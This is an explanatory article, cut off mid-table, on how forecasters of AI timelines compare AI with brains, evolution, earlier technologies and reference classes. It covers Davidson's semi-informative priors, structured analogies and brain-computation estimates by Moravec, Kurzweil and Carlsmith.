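# Comparing AI progress with brains, evolution and other technologies in forecasting

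## What a comparison across fields is and why forecasters of AI use one

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to estimate when computer systems will reach some level of ability and how much will change once they do. Many of them compare AI with something that people have already measured or lived through, such as the human brain, the evolution of animals, a professional at work or the spread of electricity, and apply a number or pattern from it to AI.

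### Why forecasters compare at all

People usually estimate the probability of an event by counting past cases. An insurer who wants the chance of a fire in a wooden house looks up what share of wooden houses burned in past years. Forecasters of advanced AI have no past cases to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) still defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a "hypothetical" system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

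*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates the chance of AGI by counting past successes and failures. AI research is usually said to have begun at Dartmouth in 1956, and by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. A forecaster who took the success rate of 0 out of 64 as the probability would have to rule AGI out for every future year. To avoid this problem, the mathematician Laplace proposed adding two imaginary observations, one success and one failure. The chance of AGI in the next year then becomes 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 is about 20%.

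Davidson rejects that figure too. Laplace's rule implies that the first year of research had a 50% chance of success, which is far too high for a project this difficult. To find a better starting value, he looked at other technologies that researchers had set out to build, or that had changed work and society, and settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. After further adjustments, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. He attributes this wide range to the choice of past cases, which he calls "highly subjective". His probabilities are degrees of belief, meaning how confident it is reasonable to be, because there is no frequency to base them on. The result still depends on judgment, but the judgment is now about which past inventions AGI resembles, which other people can dispute with evidence.

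Forecasters compare AI with other fields because AI's record of its own progress leaves two questions open. Bengio and colleagues report that the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. That rate doesn't show how much computation general intelligence would require, and the only working example of general intelligence is the human one. It also doesn't show how long the growth will last, so forecasters who want evidence on that look at when other technologies that rose quickly levelled off.

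### The five parts of a comparison

Any comparison of this sort has five parts: a comparison case, a measure, a conversion rule, a set of conditions held equal, and a step from the comparison to a forecast. People who disagree about a forecast often differ on only one of these parts, so it helps to examine each one separately.

The comparison case is what the forecaster compares AI to, such as a brain or the electric motor. The measure is the quantity used to compare them, such as operations per second, errors per hundred questions, or years to reach half of households. The right measure is rarely obvious. For example, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) treats computing power as several quantities, including the number and type of operations per second, the amount of memory, and how fast information moves from one place to another. A machine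 with fast arithmetic but too little memory will be idle much of the time.

The two sides of a comparison are rarely measured in the same units, so the forecaster also needs a conversion rule. Carlsmith, in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), illustrates the problem with a builder who wants to make a brick bridge across a river and has only a steel bridge as an example. The builder can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel. If the answer is 100,000, then that many bricks are enough, though a better design might need far fewer. But the question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge has no answer until someone specifies in what respect they should be equivalent.

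An estimate can depend mostly on the rule used to convert one quantity into another. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates how many AI systems with traits such as agency and personality might exist in the coming decades. One of its two methods starts from projections of the world's stock of AI chips. To convert chips into a number of systems, Shiller has to assume how much computation each system uses, which can't be learned by inspecting the chips.

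The conditions held equal are whatever the forecaster fixes on both sides, such as the task, time limit, tools and budget, so that the difference in the measure is meaningful. Davidson includes cost in his definition of AGI, which must do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person can, for no more money than the person would cost. Without that condition, the event he is forecasting could arrive earlier, as a machine that nobody can afford to run. Carlsmith assumes in his estimates that memory and communication are adequate, and he warns that the estimates therefore can't be used to tell which actual computers could match a person.

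A comparison does not give a date unless the forecaster adds a claim about what the measured quantity brings about. Carlsmith found that computers that existed in 2020 had enough raw speed to meet the estimates for the brain that he thought most plausible. He added that this did not mean machines as capable as the brain were close, because someone would still have to create the software, and he had not studied how hard that would be.

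### A calculator and an accountant

An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. An accountant and a pocket calculator both multiply two four-digit numbers. The accountant takes 60 seconds with pen and paper. The calculator shows the product a tenth of a second after the last key is pressed, but a person needs about 5 seconds to enter the numbers. A human body uses roughly 100 watts, and the calculator uses perhaps a ten-thousandth of a watt. The accountant's working day consists of 20 different tasks, from filing a tax return to phoning a client about a suspicious invoice.

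| Measure | What counts | Accountant | Calculator | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one multiplication | Calculating time only | 60 seconds | 0.1 seconds | Calculator, 600 times |
| Speed of one multiplication | Entering the numbers as well | 60 seconds | 5 seconds | Calculator, 12 times |
| Energy per sum | The device only | 6,000 joules | 0.0005 joules | Calculator, 12 million times |
| Energy per sum | The person at the keys as well | 6,000 joules | 500 joules | Calculator, 12 times |
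| Range of tasks | Tasks completed unaided, out of 20 | 20 | 0 | Accountant |

In the table, the calculator is faster and uses less energy, while the accountant can do a wider range of tasks. The table doesn't show which is better overall, because there is no standard way to weigh energy savings against the ability to do tax returns. The size of the calculator's lead also depends on what is counted. Its energy advantage falls from a factor of 12 million to a factor of 12 when the energy used by the person pressing the keys is included. Even which one is faster depends on the calculation. The accountant can answer 20 times 15 in a second, before anyone could type it in.

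Predicting from the top row that calculators will replace accountants requires a further assumption, that clients pay accountants mainly to multiply. Measurements of speed cannot establish this.

Serious forecasts are sensitive in the same way. Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 using three measures of past AI research effort, keeping the starting assumptions near the middle of his range. The chance was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' work, and 15% when he counted growth in computation.

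### Four families of comparison and their vocabulary

One long-standing type of comparison is between the computing power of brains and that of machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both based well-known forecasts on when available hardware would match the brain. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures the rate, in operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) gives the conversion between them. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 86,400 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds.

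These numbers are so large that forecasters talk in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. From 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is four orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten thousand. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs up to 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The chip just described would take about 3,000 years to complete one such run.

A second family of comparisons concerns learning, because building an AI model takes far more computation than using it. In training, the model responds to an example, and a program compares the response with the correct answer and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes a model that learns to tell dogs from cats using a million labelled photographs. Running the model means using it after training. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition model that takes about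 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. The speed of an adult brain is comparable only to running a model. For training, forecasters have used comparisons with childhood, in which one brain learns what an adult knows, and with evolution, which produced brains able to learn it. Karnofsky describes an estimate that training advanced AI would take about as many computations as all the animals in history performed. He thinks this is very conservative, since machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection.

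Other researchers compare how people and machines perform the same task, without drawing on biology. They often use a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. This avoids converting between neurons and chips, but benchmarks become outdated as AI improves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests "being outpaced by the progress they were built to measure". Forecasting from benchmark scores is also harder than it looks. Bengio and colleagues warn that 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark does not imply that a model can build working software. Some researchers therefore score AI by the length of the jobs it can finish, measured by how long a human professional needs for them.

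The remaining family of comparisons is between AI and earlier technologies. Forecasters often want a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in past cases they regard as similar. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, gives an example in its instructions. If incumbents have won 60% of past elections, the base rate for the next incumbent is 60%, before anyone considers the candidates. The same instructions suggest using the adoption rates of similar technologies to estimate the chance that a new one will spread widely within five years.

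Forecasters can also use earlier technologies to illustrate how AI might progress. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI up to 2030, developed by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, each with a historical parallel. Progress might stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did at about 500 knots after rising quickly from 1930 to 1960. It might slow, as the discovery of antibiotics did once researchers had found the easy ones. It might continue at its present rate, as progress in computer chips did when their power doubled about every two years for five decades. Or it might accelerate, as DNA sequencing did between 2000 and 2020. Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible. The historical cases make the scenarios easier to picture, but they aren't evidence for one scenario over another.

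In any family, a careful forecast ends in a probability distribution, which spreads the forecaster's belief over all the possible answers. The median is the point that splits this belief in half. Karnofsky's example is a 2020 forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. The forecast gave a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100, so its median is 2055. Someone who repeats only that year leaves out the chance of more than 10% that transformative AI arrives by 2036 and the chance of about 20% that it arrives after 2100 or never.

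A forecaster first has to choose what to compare AI with, because that choice limits which measures make sense. The next step is measurement, and each family of comparisons poses different problems, from counting operations in living tissue to deciding when a new technology began. Only then can the forecaster turn the comparison into a date. The 2020 forecast in Karnofsky's example shows this last step in full. It started from biological anchors, which are estimates of the computation needed for advanced AI, taken from quantities in biology. The accuracy of earlier forecasts is the best guide to how much uncertainty a new one should carry.

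## Choosing what to compare AI with

Forecasters who compare AI with electricity tend to expect it to spread through every industry over several decades, while those who compare it with nuclear weapons think about arms races and inspections. They may agree on every fact about today's AI systems and still expect different futures because they are reasoning from different cases. Almost anything resembles AI in some respect, so resemblance alone is a poor reason for choosing a case.

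### When a likeness supports a conclusion

In an argument from analogy, two things share some known features, the first has a further feature, and the arguer concludes that the second probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as Earth does, and that several have moons. Earth has life, so he thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that the other planets might have it too.

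Counting shared features is a bad way to judge an argument from analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that lines of the same length do, however many logical properties the two relations share.

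Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a stricter standard in 1966. She listed the features of the known case and the new case in two columns, with similarities running across the columns and causal relations running down each one. On her account, an analogy supports a conclusion only if, in the known case, the shared features are causally connected to the feature the arguer wants to infer in the new one. There must also be no strong reason to deny that the same kind of cause operates in the new case, and no known essential difference between the cases. Reid listed moons and rotation without establishing that they were causally connected to life.

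The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hesse's causal condition as slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning. He was right, even though he didn't know the cause. But his next sentence was "Let the experiment be made," and a list of similarities was enough to justify a test. Forecasters of advanced AI mostly can't run such a test, so they need a causal reason more than Franklin did.

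Psychologists studying how people think reached a similar view. Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, published in 1983, treats an analogy as a match between relations. Gentner and Smith (2013), in *Analogical Learning and Reasoning*, define it as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different objects. An electric circuit resembles plumbing in this sense, because the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, just as the pressure difference along a pipe equals the water flow times a constant. Someone who knows that doubling the pressure difference doubles the flow can therefore infer that doubling the voltage doubles the current. The inference works even though water and electrons look nothing alike, but it covers only what depends on the shared relation, so the fact that a cut pipe spills water doesn't imply that a cut wire spills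 electricity.

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes research in which people faced with a new case tended to recall past cases that shared its surface features rather than its relations, though she notes that others later disputed this. If the finding holds, a chatbot that writes fluent sentences will remind people of a person, whether or not it produces them in a similar way.

In his 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*, the philosopher Paul Bartha turned these ideas into two requirements. Someone arguing by analogy must state the connection that holds in the known case and give some reason to think it could extend to the new one. Neither requirement gives the analogy a score, and Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formula. A forecaster therefore has to judge each analogy by the facts of its subject.

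A dispute about publishing AI research illustrates these requirements. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas, describes people who argued for open publication by comparing AI research with computer security. In that field, announcing a flaw in a program has traditionally helped defenders because the program's makers can then repair it. But some dangerous uses of AI exploit weaknesses in society that a software patch can't fix, such as people's readiness to believe a forged message. The two fields are similar, but the repair that made disclosure useful in computer security may not be available for AI.

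### Six common comparisons

Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and grouped them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what effects it has. Making Science Public (2025), a blog on the language of science, found that the range of AI metaphors had shifted barely a year after it catalogued them in August 2024, when most emphasised wonder and usefulness.

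The choice of comparison can change what people recommend. In a 2011 experiment cited by the Institute for Law & AI, readers who saw crime described as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies, while those who saw it described as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. A majority in both groups still preferred law and order.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng popularized the comparison with electricity by calling AI "the new electricity", and concluded that AI would transform nearly every industry. The argument is that both are general inputs. A factory with power can run any machine, and a firm with a capable AI model can apply it to many tasks. The comparison is weaker where uniformity matters, because one unit of electricity is as good as another, but a model may draft a contract well and get a sum wrong. Generators also don't help design better generators,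 whereas AI systems already write software for AI research. Even if the comparison holds, it doesn't support a forecast of rapid economic change, because electricity took decades to raise productivity.

People usually invoke nuclear weapons to argue for international control. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that the most powerful AI might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Nuclear inspection works because bomb fuel is scarce and takes large plants to make. The comparison may hold for training AI, since the data centres used to train the largest models are big enough to find, but it may fail after that, since a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Making Science Public (2024) quotes a critic who thought that rules modelled on nuclear ones would fail to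 stop people building powerful AI and would protect technology companies from competition.

The Industrial Revolution serves more as a measure of size than as a model of how events will unfold. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI uses it this way, which doesn't require AI to resemble a steam engine. Some people go further and infer that workers will find new jobs, as they eventually did after machines took over spinning and weaving. Those workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. If AI learns to do most mental work too, displaced workers may not have such tasks to move to.

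The history of flight suggests that AI researchers might succeed without copying the brain. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig observe in their standard AI textbook that people succeeded in building aircraft once they stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. Experts were still arguing about how birds soar when the first aeroplanes flew, which suggests that engineers can also build something before scientists can explain how the natural version works. But everyone could see whether an aeroplane had left the ground, while researchers disagree about what would count as general intelligence, so it is harder for them to tell when a design is getting closer.

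Comparing AI with a new species usually leads to a warning. Russell has pointed out that gorillas now depend for their survival on the choices of a more intelligent species, and that people could end up in the same position with AI. The argument holds only if intelligence gave humans their power over gorillas, which is plausible, and if AI systems pursue aims that conflict with human ones. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, but developers choose what to train AI systems for, so a forecaster needs separate evidence about which aims the systems acquire.

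Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that researchers build a machine like a child's mind and then educate it. Hans Moravec later called AI systems "mind children", which the Institute for Law & AI reads as invoking the duties of parents and the idea that humanity sets a good or bad example. Both comparisons assume that a machine learns from its teachers roughly as a child does. But a child's upbringing works on an inherited brain and human needs, which a machine lacks. A trained AI system can also be copied many times, unlike a child, so raising a child is a bad guide to how quickly trained AI could spread.

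### The reference class problem

An analogy with one past case can suggest that something might happen. To estimate how likely it is, a forecaster usually needs a base rate, and so has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate that rate. But every event belongs to many sets, each with its own rate. For example, a wooden house might be near a fire station and have an owner who smokes. An insurer could estimate its fire risk from the fire rate for wooden houses, for houses near a fire station, or for houses whose owners smoke.

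Narrowing the class until it fits the house exactly doesn't help, because the class then contains only that house, which hasn't burned down yet. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They once saw it as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency, but Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it also affects rival accounts, including the view that probability is a reasonable degree of belief. On that view, a person still has to decide which facts about the house to base the belief on.

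Davidson's estimate of when AGI will arrive is a good place to see how much this matters, since his calculation is simple enough to do by hand. (Hájek was one of its reviewers.) He counts each year of AI research as one trial, and the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success in the first year, and n is the number of years so far without success. The term v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson calls it the number of "virtual successes", as though the forecaster had seen that many successes before research began. He prefers a value between 0.5 and 1, and found that his results changed little within this range. Setting v to 1 makes N easy to interpret, because the chance of success within the first N − 1 years is then one half.

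The chance of success over several years follows from the formula. With v at 1, next year fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the year after with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

If the chance of AGI in the first year was 1 in 300, and the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 count as failures, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 16 divided by 379, or 4.2%.

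The choice of reference class affects N. Davidson used several classes. One contains ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years, and drew from them an optimistic first-year chance of 1 in 50 and a conservative one of 1 in 300. The conservative figure is meant to account for the fields that failed, which a list of successes omits. Another class contains technologies that transformed work and society. Such changes are so rare that he took 1 in 130 as an upper limit for AGI. A third contains well-known mathematical conjectures, of which about 1 in 170 is solved each year.

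The choice of start date changes n. Besides 1956, Davidson considered 2000, roughly when a brain's worth of computing power first became affordable. He also tried 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson calculated the first and last rows, and the middle rows come from putting his other first-year chances into the same formula.

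| Reference class | First-year chance | Start in 1650 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies, optimistic | 1 in 50 | 3.7% | 12% | 19% |
| Transformative technologies, upper limit | 1 in 130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1 in 170 | 2.9% | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| Ambitious technologies, conservative | 1 in 300 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The answers range from 2.3% to 19%, a factor of about eight, without any disagreement about AI itself. The widest gap between rows comes from two interpretations of the same class. Choosing a class therefore doesn't determine the number, because the forecaster still has to decide how to interpret a short and selective list of cases. The start date matters most when the first-year chance is high, because a forecaster who expected early success learns more from each failure.

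An absurdly early start date can still distort the estimate. Someone might say that people have tried to automate their work since 5000 BC. Starting then, with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, gives an estimated chance of 0.22%. Davidson argued that ancient years should count for less than modern ones because they saw far less technical progress. When he weighted the years by economic growth, the estimate rose to 2.7%.

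One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's 2022 explanation of the method, called the framework "useless" because a "first trial" of AGI research has no clear meaning. Davidson can answer part of this. He chooses the first-year chance by asking how likely success would be over a longer period, such as 20 years, and the result then hardly changes if a trial lasts a month instead of a year. But he can't point to a fact that makes one value for that chance correct. Another reader, responding to *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, noted that the same reasoning ought to work for mind reading or for medicine that defeats ageing. Davidson had used this point as a check, because a method that gives a generous chance to every transformative technology scientists are working on will predict more of them per decade than anyone should expect.

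The method also omits any evidence about how close researchers are, as Davidson says. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the 4.2% estimate falls to 2.6%, because there will have been six more failures and only ten years will remain. It would fall by the same amount however much AI systems had improved in those six years. Davidson intended his figure as a starting point to adjust using other evidence, and it makes little sense to use it any other way.

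### Whether careful analogies improve forecasts

Most people who forecast by analogy do it less carefully than Davidson. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) suspected that people find one analogy that supports their forecast and then stop looking. They gave the example of an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, which American officials approved after comparing the site with Milford Haven, a port in Wales. Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

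Their remedy is to have experts supply the comparisons and an administrator derive the forecast. The experts describe as many similar cases as they can, list how each one resembles and differs from the new case, and rate its similarity from 0 to 10. They also mark which possible outcome of the new case matches what happened in the old one. The administrator then follows a rule fixed in advance and predicts the outcome matched to the highest-rated case.

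Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested this method on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts that had already happened and offered three to six possible outcomes for each. Guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time. Experts using their own judgment were right 32% of the time, and forecasts from structured analogies 46%.

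Accuracy rose with the number of cases an expert could recall. Forecasts based on a single analogy were right 38% of the time, and those based on two or more were right 56% of the time. Accuracy was 60% when the expert had several analogies and direct experience of the closest one. Years of work in conflict management didn't improve the forecasts. The fixed rule did better than the experts who had supplied the analogies. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted their own analogies, the expert was right 25% of the time, and the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

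These results deserve some caution because they cover only eight conflicts, and the 60% figure rests on only 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the two methods at random. The unaided group included people who had been asked for analogies and couldn't think of any, although these people did slightly better than the rest of the group. In the nurses' dispute, unaided experts did better than those using analogies, by 73% to 57%.

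The more important difference between these problems and forecasting advanced AI is probably that many people have lived through a strike or a takeover, but nobody has direct experience of a machine that can do all human mental work. The experiment supports looking for several cases and setting the rule beforehand. It gives no reason to expect 60% accuracy, or any other particular figure, on questions about AI.

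### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether any class fits

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, debated how suddenly advanced AI would change the world. Much of their disagreement was about which past events, if any, could serve as evidence.

Hanson reasoned from the history of economic growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years once they industrialized. The move to farming multiplied the growth rate by roughly 280, and the move to industry multiplied it by roughly 60. If AI brought a third transition of similar size, the doubling time would drop from 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. Hanson expected this growth to be spread across many groups, because no single farm or factory took over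 the world in the earlier transitions. Many groups adopted the new methods and traded with one another.

Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI was too new to fit this class. Through farming and industry, people improved their tools, but the human brain that invented them stayed much the same. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the inventor. Each improvement could make the next one easier, and one project might pull far ahead before its rivals could copy it. He considered averages of past cases reliable when the new case comes from the same source, as when students estimate how long their next essay will take. If the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, he said, the forecaster is making an analogy and should say so.

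The history of nuclear weapons gives his position some support, because knowledge of the mechanism gave a better forecast than the record of earlier devices. A chart of the power of chemical explosives up to 1940 would not have suggested the atomic bomb. But physicists could calculate, from the masses of atoms before and after fission, that fission would release millions of times more energy per kilogram than any explosive then in use.

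But physicists had measured those masses, and nobody in 2008 had comparable measurements of an AI improving itself. Forecasters could learn from Yudkowsky's argument which cause to worry about, but not how strong it would be. Hanson had two transitions to work with, and the speed-up in one was more than four times that in the other.

Yudkowsky's test for a proper class doesn't settle the matter either. Farming and industry differ enormously, and whether AI differs from them even more depends on which features are compared. AI could be a third member of the series if judged by its growth rate, but it breaks from the series in what does the inventing. The two men were disagreeing about the causes of growth, so a forecaster who wants to choose between them has to study those causes directly.

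### What people mean by the "outside view"

Debates like this one often use two terms from psychology. The inside view is an estimate based on the details of one's own project, and the outside view is an estimate based on the record of similar projects. For example, Daniel Kahneman once worked with a small team on a new course for Israeli high schools, and he asked each member how long it would take to prepare a proposal. They answered between 18 and 30 months. He then asked an experienced member about similar teams, and the man recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the project.

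The term later spread to other kinds of reasoning. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people interested in AI forecasting should stop using it. He recalled hundreds of conversations in which people had used it to mean counting similar cases, extending a trend, drawing a loose analogy, deferring to experts, or distrusting any conclusion that sounded strange. Kahneman's story supports counting similar cases, but it offers no evidence that strange-sounding conclusions are usually false. The shared label lets the other methods benefit from the reputation of counting similar cases.

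Kokotajlo thought the outside view would work better the more times people had seen AGI arrive. He opened with someone's opposite claim, that because no one has ever seen AGI arrive, any attempt to understand it must rely on the outside view.

Some readers objected that most people pay too little attention to past cases, and that a familiar term encourages them to consider such cases at all. Kokotajlo replied that he objected only to using one name for different methods, not to the methods themselves. Under his proposal, a forecaster who has counted cases can say "reference class forecasting", and one who has compared AI with electricity can say "analogy", so readers will know what kind of evidence to ask for. By this standard, the mathematical conjectures Davidson uses are a reference class for forecasts about conjectures but an analogy for forecasts about AGI.

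### A procedure for choosing

A forecaster can guard against most of these problems by making the choices in a set order and writing them down.

1. State the question narrowly enough that a past case could answer it. "How long did it take for half of firms to use the technology?" is a question about electricity. "How big a deal was it?" hardly is.
2. List several reference classes or single cases before judging any of them. Green and Armstrong asked for as many as the expert could recall and left the ratings until afterwards. The list should include cases likely to give a high answer and cases likely to give a low one.
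3. Beside each entry, write what caused the outcome in the past and why the same cause should operate for AI. Then write down the most important difference. Maas suggests asking what a comparison hides and what follows from hiding it. A class with no causal reason beside it should get little weight, however good its data. Mathematical conjectures gave Davidson his best data, and he considered them his least informative class, because he doubted that solving one was much like developing AGI.
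4. Fix the start date, the measure, the weight of each class and the rule for combining them, all before calculating the answer.
5. Run the calculation for every class on the list and publish all the results, including those that received little weight.

The fourth step is the hardest to follow. Davidson sometimes adjusted his inputs when they led to a probability he found unreasonable, and he said so. There is a case for doing this, since an absurd result can expose a bad assumption. But the forecaster's earlier opinion has then helped produce the answer, so the answer can't count as independent support for that opinion. A forecaster who changes an input after seeing the result should report the figures before and after, and the reason for the change.

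## Measuring brains and computers in the same unit

Forecasters usually compare AI with the human brain in operations per second. Manufacturers publish that figure for their chips, but nobody can measure it directly in a brain. Every estimate for the brain therefore starts from something researchers can count, such as cells or nerve fibres, and needs a rule for converting that count into the amount of arithmetic that would do the same job.

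### Moravec's retina and Kurzweil's connections

Moravec, who built robots that could see, based his estimate on the retina, the part of the nervous system that most resembled his own programs. The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) treats each fibre as signalling an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching a million fibres, each sending ten signals a second, would therefore take about 10⁹ instructions per second.

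He then multiplied by the size of the brain relative to the retina, and the result depended on how he measured size. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled by the number of neurons, the cells that carry most of the brain's signals, and got 10¹³ operations per second. In *The Universal Robot*, he described this as equivalent to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers, which were among the fastest machines of the time. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains that he later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ operations per second. But in 1998 he also put the number of neurons at 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. Scaling by that ratio of 1,000 would give only 10¹².

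Moravec checked his 1998 figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose machine running about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, which is about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so the near equality of the two players supported the estimate. The support is weak because nobody had measured what share of a brain goes into chess. The match is also consistent with a brain figure of 10¹⁶, if Kasparov applied about one part in 3,000 of his brainpower to chess.

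In *Mind Children*, Moravec forecast that, if the hardware trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a dialogue with partly imaginary versions of earlier forecasters, instead has Moravec predict human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec later doubted that anyone would use a supercomputer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". In 1998 he expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s, and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

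Moravec linked hardware to ability by claiming that AI improves about as fast as its researchers' computers do. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), Robin Hanson asked which researchers' computers he meant. Hanson pointed out that if the typical researcher's machine set the pace, a funder could speed up the field by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec maintained that computer power was the limiting factor under the conditions of the time.

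Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The 200 is the least certain of these numbers. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and Yudkowsky puts a typical neuron's maximum at about 200 spikes a second. Carlsmith found an average of 0.1 to 1 a second most plausible. With that average, Kurzweil's method gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴, which happens to match Moravec's two figures.

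Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computation around 2023. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his later book *The Singularity Is Near*, he lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁶ but kept the date. He could keep it because he thought computing power per dollar was doubling about every year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by little more than three years, and a thousandfold error moves it by ten. Mistakes about the brain therefore have a fairly small effect on the predicted hardware date, as long as the trend in computing continues.

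The predicted date for AI itself isn't protected in this way, because it also depends on software. Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected the software to come largely from scanning brains and copying their design. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his book by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, reports two predictions. A machine will pass a Turing test, in which it has to converse like a person, by 2029, and a technological "singularity", a change fast enough to transform society, will occur around 2045. AI Impacts concluded that the 2045 date came largely from projecting hardware and guessing how much computation would cause such a disruption.

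### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020) describes his four methods, two of which he applied in more than one way.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
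|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between brain cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Moravec's figure for the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional | AI models that predict signals from the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional | AI models that recognise images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | The brain's energy supply | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | How a computer chip moves information | 10¹⁴ or less |
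| Communication | How supercomputers move information | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

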